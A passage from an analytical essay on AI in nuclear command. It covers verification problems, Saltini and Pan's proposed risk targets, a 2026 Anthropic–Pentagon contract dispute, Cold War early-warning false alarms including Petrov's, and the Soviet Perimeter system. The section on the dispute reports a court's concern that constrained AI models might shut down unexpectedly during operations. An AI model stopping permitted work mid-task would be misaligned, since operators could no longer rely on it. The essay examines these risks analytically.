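Lin thinks that any agreement to limit AI in nuclear command would be "fundamentally unverifiable." Earlier arms control dealt with things that satellites could observe, such as missile silos, submarines under construction and missile tests. AI development happens indoors, and civilian demand drives most of it. Inspectors on site would do little better, because they would need to see the code running on a computer, and a government determined to cheat could easily disguise the code's purpose. A state that signed such an agreement would also give up useful capabilities without knowing whether its rivals had done the same. Lin concludes that states should not rely on mutual restraint.

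Human control is, if anything, harder to inspect than software. An inspector could copy every parameter of a learned system and still not know how it would behave. But a promise of human control is partly a promise about how officers will act during a few minutes of a future crisis, and a government could show inspectors a sound procedure and change it the next day.

Unverified promises may still do some good by setting expectations. Lin calls the existing ones "useful and helpful", though he thinks they don't go far enough. Saltini and Pan (2024) warn in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* that other states may misread the intentions of a nuclear-armed state that has made no explicit commitment. A public pledge also gives officials something to cite against a commander or contractor who proposes more automation, and makes an open reversal embarrassing.

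This reply is more convincing for some promises than for others. Most leaders already want to keep the launch decision for themselves, as Singer argues, so a pledge to do so needs little checking unless they come to fear a decapitation strike. But commanders want AI for warning and advice because it is fast, and each side has reason to suspect that the other is using it this way. Promises about these uses are therefore the most valuable and the least dependable.

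Saltini and Pan propose that governments set a limit on risk instead of prescribing a human role. They borrow the idea from nuclear power regulation. In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set a benchmark of less than one large release of radioactive material per million years of a reactor's operation. Engineers estimate such risks by calculating the chance that each safeguard fails in turn. States could likewise agree to keep the risk of an accidental nuclear launch below, say, 1 in 10 million a year.

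Suppose, using invented figures, that a warning system falsely reports an attack once in ten years, that its backup fails to correct one such error in 100, and that people fail to catch one in 100 of those that remain. The chance of a launch from this cause is 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 100,000 a year, which is 100 times too high. If people caught only half of the errors that reached them, the chance would be 1 in 2,000 a year.

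The method has an advantage over counting accident-free years because engineers can test some of the safeguards separately. It also shows how much a promise of human control depends on how well the people do their jobs. But multiplying the chances is valid only if each one takes account of the failures before it, and an error convincing enough to fool the backup may well fool the officers too. Saltini and Pan acknowledge that such methods are weak at assessing human and organisational failures, and that governments may find the risk impossible to quantify with confidence. A numerical target would not solve Lin's problem either, because to check it a rival would need a detailed account of how the other side's nuclear command could fail, which any government is very unlikely to share.

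### When a supplier says no

Caution could also come from the companies that build the software. In a 2026 dispute with the Pentagon over autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, the American AI company Anthropic held to limits that the government wanted removed. The dispute did not concern nuclear command, but it is the clearest case so far of a leading supplier resisting a nuclear-armed government in this way.

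Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). It relaxed some of its terms for national security work but still prohibited using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that AI contracts allow "any lawful use." Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes what followed, drawing on the later court opinion. On 24 February Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept this term. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared the use of Claude in the department's systems a "significant supply chain risk," and on 6 March the department's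 chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

The courts have split. In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down a parallel designation under a different law, ruling that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's other designation by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail. Anthropic argued that AI is not yet reliable enough for safe use in autonomous weapons. The dispute is close to the always/never dilemma of nuclear command, because Anthropic feared that a weapon would act when it shouldn't, while the judges gave weight to the Pentagon's fear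 that Anthropic's software would not act when it should.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, judged a rehearing likely, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

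Whatever the court decides, Anthropic's refusal did not bind the Pentagon. It kept one company's models out of certain uses and left the military free to buy from someone else. Anthropic puts its lost business at billions of dollars. Suppliers would have more influence if they all refused, or if one had a product that nobody could match. Even then, a government with enough money and engineers could build its own.

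The dispute also makes the law more important. If a contract allows any lawful use, only statutes and the Pentagon's own rules limit what the military can do with the supplier's AI. The statute on nuclear weapons, Section 1638, forbids nothing outright, and in June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite its directive on autonomous weapons. The Senate committee's ban on AI launch decisions would be stronger than either, because no president could rescind it alone, but it would still leave the use of AI for warning and advice to the Pentagon's discretion.

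## False alarms in Soviet and American early warning

Most promises of human control over nuclear weapons still allow machines to do early warning, and machines have done much of that work since 1960. They have repeatedly reported attacks that were not happening. No false alarm has led to a nuclear launch, which is evidence that governments are cautious, but the strength of that evidence depends on why no launch followed.

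### Petrov and the five missiles

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet computer indicated that the United States had launched a missile. A few minutes later it indicated several more. The officer on duty, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the alarm to be false.

The reports came from Oko ("Eye"), a network of satellites that looked for the hot exhaust plumes of missiles rising from American silos. American warning satellites looked straight down and detected plumes against the ground and clouds. Podvig's *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (2002) explains that Oko's first satellites could detect a plume only against the blackness of space. They had to view the American missile fields at a low angle, near the edge of the Earth's disc, so that a climbing missile would appear above the horizon. Forden's *False Alarms in the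 Nuclear Age* adds that this view was supposed to reduce false alarms, because sunlight reflected from clouds or snow would have to pass through a lot of atmosphere to reach the satellite.

To get the right angle, the satellites followed long elliptical orbits that rose to nearly 40,000 kilometres over the northern hemisphere and dipped to about 600 over the southern. Each satellite orbited twice a day and could watch the missile fields for about six hours. Four satellites were enough to keep watch all day, but the designers planned for nine because sunlight was less likely to blind several at once.

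That night the Sun, a satellite and the missile fields lined up so that high clouds reflected an unusual amount of sunlight towards the satellite. Forden suggests this may have been the first such alignment since the system entered service. The software misidentified the reflections as missile plumes and, by Petrov's account, counted five.

*Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) gives the most careful reconstruction of what happened next. At Serpukhov-15, the satellite control centre south-west of Moscow, the computer first reported a single launch and then a "missile attack". The crew checked the equipment and software and found no fault, but the images operators could see from the satellite's sensors did not confirm a launch. Petrov thought a surprise attack unlikely even in that tense autumn, and he expected a real one to involve far more than five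 missiles. He also knew the system was new and false alarms happened. He told the next command centre that he considered the alarm false, though he said decades later that he had never been sure.

According to Podvig, the computer automatically sent the alarm up the chain of command, apparently as far as the General Staff, and Petrov's assessment followed. In the popular version, by contrast, Petrov prevented a nuclear war by keeping the alarm from his superiors. Forden similarly writes that Petrov refused to pass the alert on.

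The evidence for any version is thin. Podvig notes that almost no documents on Soviet nuclear accidents are available, so historians rely on memoirs and interviews. One semi-official Russian history even dates the episode to July. But the main facts are well supported. The satellites raised a serious false alarm, Petrov reported it as false, and a high-level commission investigated for the defence minister. The commission reportedly found that the software had misread the signal in difficult lighting.

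Several people stood between Petrov and a launch order. Serpukhov-15 reported to the command post of the early-warning army, which reported to the Air Defence Forces, which reported to the General Staff. If the General Staff had believed the warning, its duty officer would have set up a call that probably included the Soviet leader, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. Together they could have issued a "preliminary command", which switched on the system for carrying launch orders. Without it, Soviet forces physically could not carry out a launch order in peacetime.

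If Petrov had wrongly confirmed the attack, the error would still have had to get past three more command centres and the country's leaders. The leaders would normally have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before retaliating, and there would have been none. Soviet planners had considered launch on warning in the late 1960s and rejected it.

Bruce Blair, a former American missile officer who became a leading scholar of nuclear command, was less reassured. He thought Soviet leaders would have retaliated if they had been told of an attack and had only a couple of minutes to decide. Podvig has better evidence on procedure, partly from interviews with people who worked on Soviet strategic forces. But he acknowledges that the Soviet system could technically launch on warning, and leaders do not always follow procedure in an emergency. The alarm also came less than four weeks after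 the Soviet military shot down a Korean airliner, killing 269 people. War was unlikely that night, but nobody can give a precise probability.

Oko was an immature system. Of the first 13 satellites, launched between 1972 and 1979, only seven worked for more than 100 days. Each satellite carried an explosive charge that went off if it lost contact with the ground, and 11 of the first 31 blew up before engineers removed the charges in 1983. The military accepted the network for limited service in 1978, although it never had more than two working satellites that year. Until 1981, the satellites could not watch the operational missile bases from their orbits. The network entered full service in 1982, still with software problems. Its designers were nevertheless proud that computers, not people, assessed the signals.

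From 1984 the Soviet Union added satellites in geostationary orbit, where a satellite stays above the same point on the Earth. Sunlight could still cause a false reading from one of these, but it was unlikely to do so at the same moment in satellites viewing from two different angles.

### Alarms from the Moon, test data, a chip and a research rocket

On 5 October 1960, an American radar at Thule in Greenland that had entered service only days earlier reported a large missile attack. Its beam had reached the Moon, which was rising over Norway, and the echoes returned about two and a half seconds later. The designers had not allowed for echoes from so far away, so the computer treated them as objects within missile range. Roy Slemon, deputy commander of NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air-defence command, asked where the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was. Khrushchev was at the United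 Nations in New York, which made a Soviet attack on the United States hard to believe. Officers soon dismissed the alarm, though accounts differ on how long it lasted. Engineers then changed the system to reject echoes from the Moon.

The alarm of 9 November 1979 was more convincing. Shortly before 9 a.m., computers at NORAD, the Pentagon and a backup command post all showed a massive Soviet strike. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) describes missile crews strapping themselves into their chairs and preparing to launch. At least ten fighters took off, and the president's airborne command post took off without him on board. Within minutes, officers checked the raw data from satellites and radars, found no missiles and cancelled the alert.

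The usual explanation for the false alarm is that someone loaded a training tape into the live computer. NORAD (1980) investigated for four months, using a board similar to those that examine air accidents. Congress's auditor, GAO, describes the cause more broadly as test data that entered the operational system by mistake. The Pentagon then built a separate testing facility, which began work in September 1980.

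The famous phone call that woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Jimmy Carter's national security adviser, in the middle of the night with news of a Soviet attack may have come during the alarm of 3 June 1980, which began at 2:26 a.m. in Washington. The National Security Archive dates the call to 9 November 1979, but that day's alarm came at nearly 9 a.m., which is hard to reconcile with a call at night.

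That alarm is the best documented of the five, because two senators investigated it. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) reports that a display at Strategic Air Command showed two missiles launched from submarines, and 18 seconds later showed more. Bomber crews ran to their aircraft and started their engines. The display cleared, then showed land-based missiles, while the Pentagon's display showed a different attack. An airborne command post in the Pacific took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat. The incident lasted about 30 minutes, according to *False Missile Alert* (US Department of Defense, 1980), a memo to Carter.

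The cause was one faulty chip, which cost 46 cents, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*. NORAD tested its communication lines by constantly sending messages in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip changed some of the zeros to twos at random. NORAD had no display of what it was sending, so its own officers saw nothing wrong.

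Engineers changed the software to catch the error if it happened again. On 6 June NORAD ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault, and the error came back. The new software did not immediately identify it, and the bomber crews started their engines again. NORAD then stopped using attack messages to test its lines, added software to check outgoing messages and gave its officers a display of what they were transmitting. Strategic Air Command told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's warning with data straight from the sensors before alerting the bombers. These changes dealt with the known faults, but GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* found a few years later that false reports continued.

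The Soviet Union also mistook test data for an attack. On 13 January 1978, the commander of a radar site in the Far East ran its computer in training mode to impress a visiting party official, without telling his superiors. The computer sent every higher command centre, including the General Staff, a warning of a missile attack from China. According to Podvig, the early-warning army called off the alarm about seven minutes before the simulated missiles were due to land.

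The last of the five alarms, on 25 January 1995, began with a real rocket, which Norwegian and American scientists launched from northern Norway to study the northern lights. It was much larger than earlier rockets from the site, and to Russian radar operators it resembled a missile from an American submarine. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice probably never reached the operators. Forden thinks the alarm lasted less than ten minutes. Norway later improved its notification procedure.

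Accounts of the Russian response differ. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his "nuclear briefcase", the terminal that connects Russia's leaders in an emergency. Forden concludes that Russia was briefly poised to launch a full-scale attack. Common Dreams' *How a Nuclear Near-Miss in '95 Would Be a Disaster Today* (2015) argues that Russia might have launched if the same alarm had come during a political crisis. Podvig doubts that Yeltsin used the briefcase. No knowledgeable, disinterested source has confirmed that he did, and some evidence suggests that officials showed him the next day how the device worked. Forden adds that Russia's satellites were working and must have shown no attack from the American missile fields.

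### RYAN and the search for signs of war

Governments also look for signs of an attack before any missile is launched. In 1981 the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, began a worldwide programme to find out whether the West was preparing to strike first. It was called RYAN, after the Russian words for "nuclear missile attack". Moscow sent KGB stations abroad lists of signs to watch for. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, later said that these included the number of lighted windows in government buildings at night and a rise in the price of donated blood, although British donors were not paid.

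Gordievsky said that most of his colleagues did not believe an attack was coming, but reported the signs because Moscow had asked for them. This made the reports poor evidence. Lights burn late in a defence ministry for many reasons, and lit windows suggest an attack only if they are more common before one than at other times. Because officers reported every lit window without saying how ordinary it was, Moscow received more and more reports that seemed to confirm an attack was coming.

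The KGB also had a computer model that weighed about 40,000 military, political and economic factors to compare Soviet and American strength, according to a 1990 review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board. The model fixed American strength at 100. The KGB considered the Soviet Union safe at 60 or above, but by 1984 the Soviet score had fallen to 45. People had chosen the factors and their weights, although the score looked objective. A model like this cannot correct a mistaken fear if the people who choose its inputs share that fear.

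Historians disagree about how frightened Soviet leaders were and how far RYAN had developed by 1983. The programme was dangerous because it could make a false alarm from a satellite seem more believable, though it never had any control over weapons.

### Why nearly all alarms are false

When real attacks are very rare, nearly all of even an accurate detector's alarms are false, because it has far more chances to mistake a harmless event for an attack than to detect a real one. In 1979, American officers held 1,544 routine conferences about sensor readings and changes to the sensors, and another 78 about possible threats to North America, according to Hart and Goldwater, but none of these events was an attack.

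Let q again be the chance of a real attack in a given year, and let d be the chance that a sensor detects it. Let n be the number of harmless events a year that could look like a launch, and e the chance that the sensor mistakes any one of them for an attack. Then the chance that an alarm is real is approximately

(q × d) / (q × d + n × e)

Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of attack is 1 in 1,000 a year, and that a sensor detects 99% of attacks and correctly dismisses 99.9% of harmless events. If there are 2,000 harmless events a year, the sensor raises an average of 2 false alarms and 0.00099 real ones a year. Only about 1 alarm in 2,000 is real, even though the sensor is right 99.9% of the time.

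If a second sensor is equally accurate and its errors are independent of the first one's, both would report the same harmless event as an attack only once in a million events, or once in 500 years. The table shows the chance that an attack is real when all the sensors report one. The last column assumes a severe crisis in which the chance of attack has risen to 1 in 10 for the year.

| Sensors reporting an attack | False alarms per year | Chance it is real, ordinary year | Chance it is real, crisis year |
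|---|---|---|---|
| One | 2 | 0.05% | 5% |
| Two, with independent errors | 0.002 | 33% | 98% |
| Two, where the second repeats 1 in 100 of the first's errors | 0.02 | 5% | 83% |
| Three, with independent errors | 0.000002 | 99.8% | Over 99.9% |

In an ordinary year, an attack warning is more likely to be false than true, even when two independent sensors agree. An officer who doubts the warning because an attack would make no political sense is reasoning well. Petrov and Slemon both did something like this.

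Using several sensors helps much less if their errors overlap even slightly. In 1979 several command posts showed the same attack, but their agreement meant little because their displays all relied on the same test data. Officers found the error by checking the satellites and radars, which the test data had not affected. According to a Cato Institute study, satellites reassured leaders in three of the four alarms from 1979 to 1995 but caused the other one, in 1983. The sensor at fault is not always the same, so a state needs several that fail for different reasons.

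The crisis column is harder to interpret. Officers should take an alarm more seriously if war really has become more likely. But if leaders only believe that it has, as RYAN's reports encouraged Soviet leaders to do, they will trust false alarms too much. Blair described a similar weakness at NORAD, which in effect gave equal weight to satellites, radars and intelligence about the enemy's intentions, and needed only two of the three for high confidence that an attack was under way. During a crisis, intelligence might point to an attack for weeks, and a single sensor error could then be enough to produce that confidence.

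### Alert officers, layered checks or luck

Hart and Goldwater credited people with the safe outcome in 1980, writing that the electronics produced false information and "the human part correctly evaluated it." Chatham House also stresses that such incidents relied on people as gatekeepers. People asked whether the attack on the screen made sense, which the computers could not do. In June 1980 the displays changed without any pattern and disagreed with one another, so officers at all the command posts suspected an error within minutes.

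People also caused some of the alarms, however, and they needed good instruments to correct them. The officers of 1979 would have had much more trouble doing so without the raw sensor data. Hart and Goldwater also wondered whether officers could have recognised a real attack that followed a burst of stray data. An officer who has learned to dismiss alarms will sometimes be wrong, though the record contains no real attack to test this.

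Podvig credits the layered checks more than any one person. He thinks other officers would probably have recognised the 1983 alarm as false without Petrov. The American record to 1980 also supports this view. Hart and Goldwater found that officers had never called a missile attack conference, the highest stage of the warning process, which would have brought in the president. They concluded that the United States had not been close to nuclear war. But each layer was a group of people with instruments and a procedure, and an error that convinced one group might have convinced the next.

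The safe outcome doesn't by itself show that the checks were good, either. If each of the five alarms had a 1 in 10 chance of causing a war, the chance of getting through all five without one would be 59% (0.9^5). If the risk was only 1 in 100 each time, the chance would be 95%. Five safe outcomes are therefore only about 1.6 times as likely under the lower risk, which is weak evidence for it. They are stronger evidence against a very high risk, since at 1 in 2 the chance of avoiding war all five times would be about 3%.

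Survivorship bias further weakens the evidence. If one of these alarms had caused a full-scale war, far fewer people would be left to study the records, and the records might not have survived. Most people able to count false alarms therefore live in a world where the alarms ended well, whatever the risk was. Secrecy also distorts the record. The public learned only decades later of a six-second false warning on 28 May 1980, caused by the same fault as the June alarms, and Podvig warns that the Soviet record is incomplete.

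The number of safeguards left when each alarm ended is a more informative measure. By that measure, the layered checks explain these five cases best, and Petrov was important but was not the last barrier. But none of the five alarms came when leaders already expected missiles within hours. The checks worked in peacetime, when officers had good reason to doubt the warnings, and it is much less certain how well they would work in a severe crisis.

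### Careful about launching, less careful about warning

Both superpowers put early-warning systems into service before they were ready. The Thule radar and Oko both raised serious false alarms soon after they began operating. GAO warned the Air Force of serious problems with a new computer system at NORAD and recommended changes. The Air Force did not act effectively on the advice and accepted the deficient system in September 1979, two months before the test data caused an alarm.

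Neither government let its early warning systems order a launch. The Soviet military was especially uneven in its caution. Podvig reports that the designers of its command system wanted an unauthorised launch to be about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid, yet the same military accepted warning satellites that often failed within months. This is understandable, because a poor warning system may be better than none as long as nobody acts on it alone. Still, caution about launching did not keep unreliable machines out of the process. The history therefore supports the narrow claim, that AI will not be allowed to order a launch, much better than the broad claim, that it will be kept away from nuclear weapons altogether.

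The Soviet Union also gave up fairly little by being cautious. Its planners expected enough missiles to survive an attack to make retaliation certain. One document suggests that they expected only about 15% of mobile launchers to survive, and thought these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. The country's geography also left it too little warning time for launch on warning to be attractive. A government that feared losing its whole arsenal, and had sensors that gave it earlier warning, might be more willing to launch on warning.

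Soviet operators knew that their warning systems often failed, so they were readier to dismiss an alarm. Their distrust gave some protection against false alarms. A more reliable system would raise fewer of them, but its operators would have less reason to doubt the ones it did raise. Scharre had this worry about AI in early warning.

The conditions that made the Soviet alarms less dangerous may not last. Russia's 2020 nuclear doctrine lists reliable data on a ballistic missile attack among the conditions for nuclear use, and a 2024 revision extends this to a massive attack by aircraft and other weapons. Podvig thinks that Russia's actual procedures may have changed little, but that a real move to launch on warning would make false alarms more dangerous. China's move towards a faster response carries a similar risk. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2016) warned of this, noting that false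 alarms are more common in the early years of a new warning system.

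## Perimeter and other ways to retaliate if leaders are dead

A country that waits for nuclear explosions on its own soil before it retaliates is unlikely to start a war over a false alarm. But by then its leaders may be dead or unable to reach their forces. The Soviet Union therefore built Perimeter, a system that could transfer the authority to launch and transmit the launch order after an attack had destroyed the command in Moscow. Many accounts call it Dead Hand (*Mertvaya Ruka* in Russian) and describe a machine that would fire the whole arsenal by itself. No other known system has come so close to giving a machine the launch decision, so whether a person still had to make that decision matters a good deal to the argument from caution.

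### Why Soviet planners feared decapitation

Soviet launch authority was so centralised that the loss of the central command post and the top leaders could have prevented any retaliation, according to Podvig's book chapter *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*. Communications were also weak, with only one military cable linking Moscow to the Far East. Aleksei Kalashnikov, who had chaired the rocket forces' committee on science and technology, calculated that the country could launch 2% of its missiles after a full-scale attack. The rocket forces' research institute put the figure at 10%.

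American policy made the fear worse. In an interview with Daily Kos (2009), David Hoffman, the journalist who wrote the late Cold War history *The Dead Hand*, dated the fear to the late 1970s, when NATO was preparing to put Pershing II missiles in Europe. In 1980 the American press reported a presidential directive that suggested striking Soviet leaders and command posts early in a war. The first Pershings reached West Germany in late 1983. According to Thompson (2009), in *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine*, Kremlin planners then assumed they would have 10 to 15 minutes between radar detection and impact. American officials said the missile had a range of about 1,800 kilometres, too short to reach Moscow from its bases, but Soviet officials didn't believe them.

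One of those officials was Vitaly Katayev, an arms adviser to the Communist Party's Central Committee. He told American interviewers that the Pershings could only have been meant for the leadership in Moscow, because they could not reach most Soviet missiles. His remark appears in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), a study for the Pentagon based on interviews with former Soviet officers and weapons designers.

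The generals also had doubts about their own leaders. In *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, Burr and Savranskaya (2009) retell a general's memory of a 1972 exercise in which Leonid Brezhnev had to press a button to order retaliation. Brezhnev trembled and asked his defence minister whether it was "definitely an exercise". He had a massive stroke four years later but stayed in office until 1982. Officers had good reason to doubt that he could make the decision in a few minutes.

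### How Perimeter worked

The fullest public description of Perimeter comes from Valery Yarynich, a colonel who helped build it and spent 30 years in the rocket forces and on the General Staff. He told Thompson that the system lay mostly dormant until a high official switched it on in a crisis. It then monitored seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory.

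If the sensors detected a nuclear explosion, the system checked whether any communication links to the General Staff's war room still worked. If some did, and a set time passed without further signs of attack, it shut down, on the assumption that someone who could order a counterattack was still alive. Thompson puts the wait at between 15 minutes and an hour. If the links were dead, Perimeter bypassed the normal chain of command and transferred launch authority to whoever was on duty in a deep bunker. The person on duty could be a minister sent there for the crisis or a 25-year-old junior officer.

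Podvig's chapter gives similar conditions for retaliating without the leader. The equipment must confirm that it has lost contact with him, detectors must register nuclear explosions inside the country, and he must have authorised this kind of strike beforehand, probably early in the conflict. A command centre could then launch with its own codes.

If the people in the bunker decided to launch, they would fire command rockets, which carried radio transmitters instead of warheads, from heavily protected silos. The rockets would fly over the missile fields for 20 to 50 minutes, broadcasting the launch order and the codes that unlocked the weapons. Missiles in silos could then launch without any action by their crews, whereas American crews must turn their keys.

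The Soviet military tested the relay on 13 November 1984. Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, reconstructed the exercise from interviews with Russians who had designed and run the system, and American officials confirmed key details. A simulated war room in Leningrad sent a message to a radio station near Moscow, which passed a launch order to a command rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site. The rocket relayed the order from space to an intercontinental missile in Kazakhstan, which left its silo and flew to a test range in Kamchatka. American intelligence tracked both launches, which were 40 minutes apart, and at first saw nothing unusual in them.

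Yarynich was proud of the design. "We remove unique responsibility from high politicians and the military," he told Thompson. Yet by his own account, machines did nearly all the work before and after the decision. They determined whether the country was under nuclear attack, whether its leaders had survived, and when authority passed to the bunker. The officers there would have had little information about the outside world except what came from the system.

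### Could it launch without a person?

Former Soviet officials have given incompatible answers about how automated Perimeter is. Blair's description also changed. In 1993 he called the system almost totally automated, but in 2007 Slate quoted him as calling the retaliation "semi-automatic".

| Witness | Position | Account of the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Varfolomei Korobushin, 1992 | Former deputy chief of staff of the rocket forces, responsible for control systems | In place; once switched on in a crisis, it needed nobody to push a button |
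| Andrian Danilevich, 1992 | Former General Staff adviser on doctrine | Considered, judged too dangerous and not developed in practice |
| Vitaly Katayev, 1993 | Former Central Committee arms adviser | Working by the early 1980s; automatic after a leader released it |
| Viktor Surikov, 1993 | Former deputy director of the missile institute where he designed the trigger | Designed and approved, then rejected by the military |
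| Bruce Blair, 1993 | American scholar of nuclear command | A small team carried out mechanical steps; the rest was automatic |
| Bruce Blair, quoted in 2007 | The same | Semi-automatic |
| Valery Yarynich, 2009 | Developer of Perimeter | Officers in the bunker could launch, but did not have to |
| David Hoffman, 2009 | Journalist and historian | Three duty officers would decide; planners thought a fully automatic version was crazy |
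| Pavel Podvig | Historian of Soviet nuclear forces | Automatic launch was in the original plan but apparently never deployed |

The sharpest conflict is between the accounts of Surikov and Korobushin. Surikov told Hines that he and his staff had designed the seismic, light and radiation sensors that would fire the command rockets if the leaders were dead or out of contact. He said the director of his institute and the party secretary in charge of military industry approved the design, but Marshal Sergei Akhromeev rejected it on Korobushin's advice. Yet nine months before Surikov's interview, Korobushin had told the same interviewers that the automatic system existed.

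Danilevich's testimony is inconsistent. He first described a rocket that launched after seismic sensors had registered a massive strike, and he seemed to think the Americans had built the same thing earlier. When the interviewer replied that a person had to push a button in the American system, Danilevich agreed. He later said that an automatic system had been too dangerous to develop, though the tape is unclear at that point.

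Some of the confusion is probably because people used the name Dead Hand for different parts of the system. The command rockets certainly existed, and they relayed orders to the silos automatically. The dispute is over whether the sensors were linked to the rockets by a circuit, as in a fully automatic design, or by people in a bunker, as in Yarynich's. Someone who knew the rest of the system well could honestly have called the whole system automatic. This explanation doesn't fit Korobushin's or Katayev's account well, since both specifically described sensors that triggered the rockets.

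The later accounts mostly agree that people had to decide, but they are not independent. Podvig acknowledges that there is almost no information about the Russian command system, and his chapter relies largely on earlier work by Blair and Yarynich. Hoffman also drew on Yarynich, who had an obvious interest in presenting his work as safe. Better evidence comes from Surikov, who had nothing to gain by saying that the military had rejected his design, and from Danilevich, who worked at the centre of the General Staff. So the Soviet Union probably considered a fully automatic version seriously, rejected it, and deployed one that left the last decision to officers in a bunker, though only the Russian archives could settle the matter.

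The rejection supports the narrow claim, but the reasons for it are less reassuring. None of these accounts involves the pride of leaders, which Singer expects to keep machines away from the launch decision. In the version that Podvig describes, the command rockets would have launched automatically unless someone stopped the countdown in time, and planners feared that nobody would be able to. Danilevich feared an accidental war. He also thought an automatic trigger was no longer necessary, because better warning and missiles ready to fire within seconds had given leaders enough time to confer. These reasons depend on circumstances, so a government that trusted its software more, or had less time, could accept the same arguments and still choose an automatic trigger. The review process is not reassuring either, since Surikov's design got past two senior officials before a marshal stopped it.

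### Did Perimeter make a false alarm less dangerous?

Yarynich argued that Perimeter made nuclear war less likely. A Soviet leader who received an ambiguous warning could switch it on and wait, instead of having to fire at once or risk losing the chance to retaliate. If the warning was a false alarm, caused by a flock of geese for example, nothing would happen. Nuclear explosions on Soviet soil are also much easier to confirm than distant missile launches. Alexander Zheleznyakov, a former Soviet space official, told Thompson that the purpose was "to cool down all these hotheads and extremists" on the Soviet side.

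A little arithmetic shows how strong this effect could be. Let p be the chance, in the leader's view, that a warning is real, and let s be the chance that his country could still retaliate if he waited. Suppose that he considers a failure to retaliate exactly as bad as launching on a false alarm, and that an immediate launch is certain to work. Waiting then costs him p × (1 − s), and launching costs him 1 − p. He should launch at once only if

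p > 1 / (2 − s)

If s is 10%, he launches whenever he thinks the warning is more than 53% likely to be real. If Perimeter raises s to 90%, he waits unless he is more than 91% sure. These figures are invented, but a higher s would make any leader who cares about retaliating more willing to wait. This kind of automation can therefore give people more time to think, which is the opposite of what most critics of military AI expect.

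This benefit must be weighed against the new risk that Perimeter itself would launch in error. Thompson asked Yarynich what would happen if a computer virus, an earthquake, a reactor meltdown and a power cut together convinced the system that war had begun. Yarynich answered that a person would still be there to stop it. This did not satisfy Thompson, because that person would be a soldier alone underground, trained to follow checklists and surrounded by signs that everyone he knew was dead. When Thompson asked what Yarynich himself would do, Yarynich said, "I cannot say if I would push the button."

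The design handles a partial attack less well than an improbable series of accidents. A few nuclear explosions could cut the lines to the General Staff while the leaders were still alive and trying to arrange a ceasefire. The sensors would correctly report explosions and the links would really be cut, so the officers in the bunker could order what Blair calls a "massive salvo" without any component having malfunctioned. Blair also warned that the danger of an accidental launch must rise in a crisis, which is when leaders would switch the system on.

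There isn't much evidence that Perimeter calmed anyone. No public account describes a leader turning it on and waiting. According to Thompson, it entered service only in 1985, more than a year after the alarm that Petrov judged false. The military also kept the option of launching quickly. Korobushin told Hines and colleagues that his main objective was a system that could launch as soon as it detected an attack, and that an order took 13 seconds to get from Moscow to every launch site. This contradicts Podvig's view that the Soviet Union planned to wait for explosions. If Korobushin was right, Perimeter supplemented launch on warning rather than replacing it.

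Because the system was secret, it could not deter the United States. George Shultz, the US secretary of state for most of the 1980s, told Thompson that he had never heard of it, and neither had the Soviet Union's lead arms negotiator. Yarynich thought a system meant to restrain Soviet leaders did not need publicity, but he wanted Russia to announce it to deter future enemies.

### Is it still switched on?

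Russia has kept Perimeter in service but, by most accounts, leaves it off in peacetime. The commander of the rocket forces confirmed in 2011 that it was operational. In a November 2018 interview, Viktor Yesin, a former chief of the forces' main staff, said that Russia had modernised it. He thought that it might become ineffective if American missiles returned to Europe, because too little of the Russian arsenal would survive for its command rockets to launch. The news agency Interfax reported the interview, and *"Dead Hand" Alive and Modernized?* translated it.

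Two years later, at a meeting with officials, Vladimir Putin disclosed a new nuclear command bunker. According to The Moscow Times (2020), he also told them to keep upgrading nuclear command and control "no matter how modern and advanced" it already was. The War Zone's *Putin Reveals Existence Of New Nuclear Command Bunker* discusses an older site at Kosvinsky Kamen, a mountain in the Urals, where about 300 metres of granite are thought to protect a bunker linked to Perimeter. No public evidence shows that Russia has added machine learning to Perimeter. Podvig described the system to Thompson as "just another cog in the machine", one of several backups.

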